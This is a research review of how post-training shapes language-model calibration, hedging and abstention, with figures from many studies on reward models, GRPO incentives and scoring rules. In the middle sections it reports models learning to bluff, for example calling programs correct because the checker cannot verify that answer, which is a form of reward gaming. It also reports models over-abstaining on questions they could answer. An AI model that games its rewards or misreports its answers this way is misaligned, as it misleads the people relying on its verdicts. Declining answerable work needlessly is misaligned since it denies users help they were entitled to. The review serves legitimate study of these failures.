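*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss of variety by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and grouping answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. This makes repeated sampling less reliable for deciding when a model should abstain, because more of the wrong answers will look unanimous.

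The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In the Zephyr family, which starts from Mistral 7B, the share of questions with a single group rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In the Tülu 3 family, it stayed at zero after supervised fine-tuning and reached 0.5% after DPO and a stage of correctness-reward training. The effect was largest in Qwen3-14B, but its cause is the least certain because Liu could not separate that model's training stages.

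The share also depends on reply length. In a smaller test of Qwen3-14B with 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200. Part of this drop comes from the method, since longer texts with the same meaning are less likely to share wording. The same problem inflates the base models' apparent variety, because ten phrasings of one answer can count as ten groups. The base figure of 1.0% therefore does not mean that the base model was in doubt about the other 99% of questions.

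### Recovering calibration by merging models

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calibration error was 0.02–0.07 in the base models and 0.33–0.66 after post-training, while accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

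They then merged the two versions by taking a weighted average of their parameters, which requires no further training. On the same kind of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.5% | not given here |
| Post-trained | 29.1% | 0.320 |
| Merged, 70% post-trained | 33.0% | 0.065 |

On a set of reasoning tasks, a merge with 90% of the weight on the post-trained version cut calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074 and kept accuracy at about 51%. These are favourable settings picked from a range, so a developer who had to choose the weight in advance might gain less. However, Hu and colleagues report that an even split works well across tests.

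Toxicity rose and instruction-following weakened as the merge gave more weight to the base model. Merging also requires access to both sets of parameters. Since the comparison covers all of post-training, it can't show how much of the lost calibration was due to preference training.

### Whether alignment makes models overconfident

Hu and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to answer options. Users never see these probabilities, which may not match the doubt expressed in a reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. The large rise in calibration error is therefore good evidence that post-training distorts token probabilities, but it doesn't prove that models hedge less in words.

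The newest models often have no published calibration results to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected calibration, but reports on later releases did not.

Preference training can also make a model more cautious. For instance, abstention improved during the preference stage of Tülu's training. This is consistent with the formula, since a reward model that scores "I don't know" above a wrong guess will make abstention more common.

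Experiments on reward models support the idea that the bias depends on the training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen reply usually contained more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging between the two replies rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen replies were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so the hedges may not have caused all of the change.

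Reward models do not penalize every way of avoiding commitment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four of them gave vague statements the higher score more often than people preferred them. A model trained on such scores could learn to replace "I'm not sure whether it was 1912 or 1913" with "in the early twentieth century", which sounds confident but does not settle the year.

Some of the bias also predates preference training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that words expressing certainty or doubt are more common in some domains of pretraining text than in others, and it found biases in four fine-tuning datasets too. A model may hedge more about medicine than about sport because the people who wrote its training text did, regardless of how much it knows about either subject.

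Many reward models favor confident answers, and many post-trained models have overconfident token probabilities, but alignment does not have to produce overconfidence. Its effect on hedging depends on the preference pairs, the reward model and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, all of which developers can change.

### Whether raters are wrong to dislike hedges

A hedge helps a reader only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model writes "I may be mistaken" in every answer, the phrase takes time to read and doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check, so raters have good reason to prefer the same answers without it.

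Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time and answers with a certainty marker 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Penalising the hedges therefore removed useful information, even though the certainty markers were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Even perfect raters could produce a harmful penalty. Suppose they see plain and hedged versions of the same answers, always choose the plain version when the answer is right, and always choose the hedged version when it is wrong. If 80% of the answers are right, they choose the plain version 80% of the time. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will learn only this average, which corresponds to a gap of

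ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

If β is 0.5 and half the replies hedge before training, 1 in 17 hedge afterwards. Hedges become just as rare on the 20% of questions where the raters wanted them. The raters made no mistakes, but the reward model lost the connection between hedges and errors, and training then amplified the average preference.

Training can also make a model hedge too much. If a judge punishes false claims but penalizes hedged ones less, a model can raise its score by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, guards against this by counting words such as "possibly" and "appears". Longer captions are allowed more hedges, and each hedge over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges cut it by about 39%. However, the rule doesn't check whether the doubt is justified.

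Better instructions can ask whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness, as the annotation prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does. The prompt also separates replies that specify exactly what is in doubt from those that express uncertainty without saying what it is about. In the prednisone example, "Probably around 100 mg" would be the vague kind, while "100 mg if she weighs 20 kg, but I need her actual weight" identifies the dog's weight as the unknown, so the owner of a 4 kg terrier would know not to give that dose.

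## How rewards for correct answers affect commitment

Correctness-reward training replaces the human rater with a program that checks the final answer. The program doesn't favor confident wording, as a reward model might, but it can still discourage doubt. It usually gives both abstentions and wrong answers zero reward, so a model trained this way loses no reward by guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guesses

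*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. A student gets no marks for a blank answer, but a guess may earn some. The scoring rule introduced earlier creates the same incentive, because without a penalty for mistakes, even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove this incentive, because the search will sometimes find nothing, and guessing will then still score better than admitting ignorance.

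Suppose two models can answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, Model A outputs "I don't know", while Model B picks one of four plausible answers and gets 10 right. Model A scores 60 and Model B scores 70, despite 30 wrong answers. If the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, Model A would still score 60, but Model B would drop to 40.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so the incentive affects that choice as well as training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair reply containing false claims.

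In their later study of four leading models, Kalai and colleagues measured how this scoring affects a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The questions did not include the scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
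|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per hundred questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

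### The guessing incentive in a training step

The same incentive operates inside group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for correctness-reward training. The model attempts a question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

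Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It abstains four times and guesses four times, and one guess is right. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the advantages are

- right guess: (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65
- wrong guess or abstention: (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The algorithm scores an abstention the same as a wrong guess. The four guesses have an average advantage of (2.65 − 3 × 0.38)/4 ≈ +0.38, so training makes the model guess more, even though three of the four were wrong. An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this scoring, because no attempt in the group can earn less than zero.

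If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This always happens when a question has no right answer. Correctness rewards therefore don't directly teach a model to answer unanswerable questions, but they do teach it to guess on hard questions that have answers, and this habit may carry over.

Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call outside programs that were unavailable or unsuitable for the request. This suggests that the reward is one cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same problem appeared when the researchers only switched reasoning on through the prompt.

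Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly a group of attempts pushes a model from one kind of reply to another. They use a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. If the model guesses with probability h, each guess is right with probability p, and abstaining earns nothing, their formula gives an average push towards guessing of

(number of attempts − 1) × h × (1 − h) × p.

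The push toward answering is strongest when the model abstains half the time, and it weakens as abstentions become rarer. If a developer switches to a better reward late in training, the change may have little effect at first because the model produces few abstentions for it to reinforce.

Their own experiments mostly concern a different flaw in rewards. A test can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. In these experiments, a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It earns b whenever it answers "correct", because the checker cannot verify that answer. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns r if the input works. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while reporting the bug earns p × r on average, where p is the chance of finding a working input. The simplest prediction is that the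 model will learn to bluff when b is greater than p × r. One of the code models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so with r = 1 it should start to bluff when b rises above 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When the risky reply had the higher average reward at the start, no run ended with the model settling for the guaranteed reward. When its average reward was lower, many runs did. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model became better at the risky reply during training. Much larger rewards for finding bugs also caused errors. When p × r was three times b, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

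### Abstention before and after reasoning training

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on how such training affects abstention. It tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing context, unclear intent, no objective answer, or an answer that may have changed since training. Some are standard science and mathematics problems with the background deleted.

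Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Abstentions included clarifying questions, corrections of false premises and replies that covered several interpretations of the question, as well as plain statements of ignorance. The model's classifications matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included a label for whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label could be wrong. The label may have biased the classifications, but such bias is less likely to explain differences between models that answered the same questions.

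The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so the main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions warranting abstention on which a model abstained. Model size had almost no effect on recall. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The type of question mattered much more. Recall was close to perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. More accurate models weren't consistently better at abstaining either. They abstained more on mathematics problems with missing context but less on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

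The researchers also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version from every stage of post-training. All of them start from Llama 3.1.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Correctness-reward training | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

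Abstention improved most reliably during DPO and fell by one or two percentage points during correctness-reward training. A drop this small could be chance, since there was only one training run at each model size. That last stage also barely changed accuracy, so it may have been too light to show the effect of heavier training.

Despite the average gains from post-training, the 8B model became worse at abstaining on questions with missing context. Most of this decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from familiarity, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the collections used in the benchmark.

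The best-known result compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, an average of 24 points that is often quoted as a 24% drop. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. In one example, s1.1 made up the information missing from a mathematics problem and then solved the altered problem.

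These AbstentionBench results show that some ways of making a reasoning model greatly reduce abstention, but they don't show that correctness rewards are the cause, although they are often cited as evidence against such rewards. Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning traces from other models. They may have learned to abstain less from teacher models trained with correctness rewards, or from traces that nearly always ended in an answer. Tülu is the only model compared directly before and after correctness-reward training, and its drop was tiny. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 69%.

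### Larger budgets, doubtful traces and a system prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long the models could reason. They cut off s1.1 at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of school mathematics problems and got worse on another. R1 Distill showed the same pattern on science questions and harder mathematics. On the easier mathematics, it often stopped before 512 tokens, so raising the limit changed little.

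On science questions with the background removed, o1's recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics problems, recall changed by at most three points. OpenAI does not disclose what the effort setting changes, so these figures cannot establish whether longer reasoning has a general effect.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces and then gave a definite answer. When the judge could read the trace as well as the reply, it found more abstentions on the unanswerable questions, but also more on the answerable ones, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of this doubt was therefore routine and gave little indication of whether the question had an answer.

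A system prompt reduced the problem by telling the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification instead of assuming what the user meant. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, with no large increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness, but the gain suggests that the models had not been using all of their ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

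All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the questions are all in English. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of six model families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain and stop reasoning if so. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones. Their non-reasoning counterparts were generally better at abstaining.

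This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm. Reasoning training makes models better at solving problems, so the gap between solving and abstaining would widen even if abstention stayed the same. The traces give clearer evidence of a problem. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of a trace, yet they wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In a small study, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

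### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't depend on how a model reached its answer. A trace that works out the answer gets the same reward as one that consists of a lucky guess followed by a justification of it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of these two kinds of trace in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*.

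They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer several times from each cut. They measured the model's confidence at each cut as the share of these answers that matched its final answer. They classed the confidence as progressive if this share tended to rise through the trace, and as premature if it showed little or no upward trend. OpenAI's o3-mini then checked each trace for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The table shows the average number of flaws per trace.

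| Benchmark | Premature confidence | Progressive confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Traces with premature confidence had 2.8 times as many flaws as progressive traces on CommonsenseQA, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many on the other benchmarks. On MuSR, the difference sometimes reversed when the researchers moved the dividing line between the two groups. Wrong answers don't fully explain the CommonsenseQA result. With a slightly stricter dividing line, 12.5% of the premature traces that reached the right answer had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the progressive ones.

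The classification considers only whether confidence rises, not where it starts. A trace whose confidence climbed steadily from 92% to 99% would count as progressive, although its answer was nearly fixed from the beginning. Another method that accounts for the size of the rise gave the same classification for more than 87% of the traces, so such cases probably don't explain the result.

The flaw checker may also be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, the model must choose which idea a man called James might not like. It reasons in the trace that James would probably favour "control model", then answers "manual". The paper counts this as a contradiction, but the answer is consistent with the reasoning, because James wouldn't dislike an idea he favours.

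Premature confidence also grew with model size. Gai and colleagues measured it on chemistry questions in base Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning. The share of traces that showed it rose with each increase in size, even among traces with correct answers. Part of this rise may be harmless, because a larger model knows more chemistry and can often answer correctly without reasoning, in which case its early confidence isn't really premature.

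### Why hard problems can entrench early commitment

The researchers used a number game called Countdown to see how premature confidence develops during training. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 by calculating 467 + 524 − 55.

During training on Countdown, some versions of Qwen2.5-3B stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When the researchers told one of these versions to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and a checker found 169 flaws in its traces. A version that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98 and had two flaws. The first version could still write something that looked like reasoning when asked, but the text helped it much less in finding the answer.

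Gai and colleagues found that training on hard problems can encourage a model to commit early, even though early guesses at these problems usually fail. They explain this with two competing forces. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by working towards an answer instead of committing early. Reasoning accessibility is how often the model already works towards its answers early in training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, so on a hard problem, careful reasoning may be the best approach and still be too rare to receive many rewards.

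In the GRPO example, this could happen if the only right answer among eight attempts comes from a lucky early guess. That attempt gets the only positive advantage, +2.65. The other seven each get −0.38, whether they reasoned carefully and made a mistake near the end or hardly tried.

The researchers tested their explanation with four versions of Countdown, grouped into two pairs. One pair differed mainly in accessibility and the other mainly in utility. In each pair, the model had less premature confidence at the end of training on the version with higher accessibility or utility. This supports the explanation, but two comparisons with one small model can't establish that it holds for reasoning in general.

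### Rewarding confidence that builds

Gai and colleagues' remedy, progressive confidence shaping, changes the advantage of each attempt. They cut the trace at six points, from before the first word to the end, and make the model answer ten times from each. This time, confidence is the share of those answers that are correct, so the existing checker can score them. They multiply the six values by fixed weights, add up the results and subtract the total from the advantage:

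new advantage = old advantage − η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆).

Here c₁ to c₆ are the confidence values in order, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, two traces that both end in the right answer would be treated like this:

- Confidence stays at 0.9 throughout. The weights add up to zero, so the total is zero and the advantage doesn't change.
- Confidence rises through 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The total is 0.03 + 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.77, so the advantage increases by 0.77.

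The method therefore puts a trace that is equally confident throughout at a disadvantage by raising the advantage of traces whose confidence builds, not by lowering that trace's own. The rise in confidence does not have to be gradual. A jump from 0 to 1 halfway through gives a total of −0.9, which earns a larger bonus than the steadier rise above. In effect, the formula favours traces that leave the answer open for about half their length.

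The largest gain came on a hard version of Countdown with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. Qwen2.5-3B solved 19.1% of the problems after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after training with the correction. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

Some of the improvement on the hard version came from partial credit. An attempt with a wrong final answer could still earn a bonus if the model had been able to give the right answer partway through. When the researchers applied the correction only to attempts with right answers, accuracy was still 24 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that discouraging early commitment helped on this task.

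Gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. Accuracy on school science questions rose by 3 to 6 points in three Qwen3 models. With 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition, a 1.5B mathematics model solved 13 instead of 11. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every training attempt requires 60 extra forced answers.

### Where confidence stays informative

Reinforcement learning can make a model commit too readily without destroying all the information about which answers are likely to be right. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

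- supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, keeping only those with right answers
- reinforcement learning with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward
- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

Confidence here means how strongly the model's next-token probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems. The first column of figures is the chance that confidence before reasoning was higher on a problem the model went on to solve than on one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns compare a majority vote among all sampled answers with a vote among only the 10% whose traces had the highest confidence.

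| Training | Solved problems ranked above failed ones | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the worst confidence signal of the four before reasoning, when it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail, and the best one after reasoning. Voting among its most confident traces then raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same method lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two trained models. More than half of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so its exact size is uncertain.

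The early signal was still informative with a score of 0.320, since an uninformative signal would score 0.5. An operator who knew that the signal was inverted could reverse it and get 0.680, which is better than the score for on-policy distillation. The score was below 0.5 on all four sets of problems, so the inversion was consistent across them, but nobody knows whether it would hold on other subjects.

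Confidence distinguished right traces from wrong ones at different points, depending on how the model was trained. In the fine-tuned model, right traces had higher confidence for most of their length, so weak ones could be stopped early. On AIME 2024, dropping low-confidence traces until only 30% of the tokens remained raised average accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong traces had almost the same confidence at the start and separated once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early in the trace, but later the wrong traces had higher confidence.

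Li and colleagues therefore tried using confidence only from the part of the trace where it had been reliable. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, this was the last 40%, and the vote among the most confident traces then reached about 63.5%. They chose these parts using AIME 2024, one of the four test sets, so the gains there may be slightly inflated. The study covers one 7B model and only mathematics. It measures only token probabilities, so it can't show whether doubt would appear in any of the three models' replies.

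Bottman and Oblomkov found another kind of information that survived reinforcement learning. In one of their logic tasks, the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and the reward led it to claim that nearly every statement did. But a probe they had trained on the model's activations before reinforcement learning could still identify the true answer afterwards.

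## Training objectives that reward honest doubt

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to act on its uncertainty, even when its activations or token probabilities contain useful information about that uncertainty. Progressive confidence shaping partly addresses this by favouring confidence that builds during reasoning, and corrected reward models partly address it by removing a penalty on hedges. Other methods include the model's uncertainty in the score.

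### Scoring stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and score both:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)².

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer at 60% confidence scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and a wrong one at the same confidence scores 0 − 0.36 = −0.36.

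If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 100% gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. An honest report gives p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would give only 0.09.

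The correctness term is necessary because, if the reward were only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules have this problem even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported honestly, would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score zero. A model would therefore score higher by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this, because its penalty can never exceed the reward for a right answer.

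They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training questions had different degrees of uncertainty. The "other tests" in the table are six sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions that they did not use in training.

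| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%.

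Stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the corrected reward models had mostly failed to achieve. On HotpotQA, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.50 after ordinary correctness-reward training and 0.69 with the new reward. However, the ordinary model had not been trained to state its confidence, and its token probabilities scored 0.72 on the same measure, although they were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. On familiar questions, the new reward seems mainly to have taught the model to report information that ordinary training had left intact. It did more on the other tests, where the newly trained model's stated confidence scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's token probabilities.

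The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but this analysis explains little of the gain. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The trained model's error was only 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to such questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

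### Charging for wrong answers

A developer can also reward abstention directly by training with the scoring rule introduced earlier, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward will answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c).

Setting c = 1 reverses the two advantages in the earlier GRPO example, where one of the four guesses was right. The abstentions now get +0.38 and the guesses average −0.38. If three of the four guesses had been right, the abstentions would have had a negative advantage, so the same reward discourages abstaining on questions the model can usually answer.

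In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions that came with retrieved web pages. When abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1, the model almost never abstained, and it got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong. When abstentions scored zero instead, wrong answers fell to 19.4% and right answers fell to 56.6%.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores r, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The shares of right answers below follow from the other two figures in each row.

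| Payment for abstaining | Chance above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best. But they measured performance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what that version of the reward maximises. A hospital might well prefer the setting in the last row of the table.

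*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) also varies the reward for abstaining, r. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that this is equivalent to varying the penalty for errors, c, with c = (1 + r)/(1 − r). A reward of 0.5 for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 3 for errors.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties and tested it on competition mathematics.

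| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per hundred and lost one right one. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 wrong answers and lost 19 right ones. The second increase is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, since 2.5 × 10 is more than 19, but it would be a poor choice for homework help.

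Mohamadi and colleagues compared these models with one trained on the calibration reward. That model answered only when its stated confidence reached c/(1 + c). At a penalty of 1, the two approaches did about equally well. At a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 91%, the calibrated model got only 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong. It withheld many right answers because its stated confidence was just below the threshold.

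The calibrated model is more practical because an operator can change its threshold without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get the same flexibility by training a single model and stating the penalty in each prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

One way to combine separate models is to send each problem to the most cautious model first and pass it to the next one whenever a model abstains. This got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, while a majority vote among 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1%. But the last model almost always answers, so about 10% of the final answers were wrong.

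### When models abstain too much

A penalty can also cause over-abstention, where a model declines questions it could have answered. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. At penalties of 1 to 5, the models abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

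Constant abstention was a training failure, not a sensible response to a high penalty. With a penalty of 20 points per error, a model that always abstains scores zero, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle. The model probably makes so many mistakes early in training that answering loses a lot of points, and it learns to abstain instead. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more. The model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300.

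*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar collapse under GRPO when all attempts at a question receive negative rewards. Its proposed remedy, Anchor, adds a correct reference reply to the model's own attempts, so there is always a good reply to reinforce. On an unanswerable question, the correct reply is to abstain.

Models can also over-abstain on a subject the training never covered. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write "I don't know" for every training question it had failed in all 256 attempts. This model declined 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. One reason may be that GRPO keeps comparing abstentions with the model's current attempts, so abstaining is no longer rewarded over answering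 once the model can answer.

Under the calibration reward, the model always gives an answer along with its confidence during training, so it doesn't learn to over-abstain. Over-abstention can then come only from the confidence threshold the operator sets. In the mathematics comparison, the calibrated model withheld 54.7% of its answers at the 91% threshold.

### Stopping when information is missing

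The three-way reward works best when every question has an answer, whether or not the model finds it. If a question lacks a necessary fact, the model should notice the gap and stop. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually noticed such gaps within the first quarter of the trace but kept reasoning.

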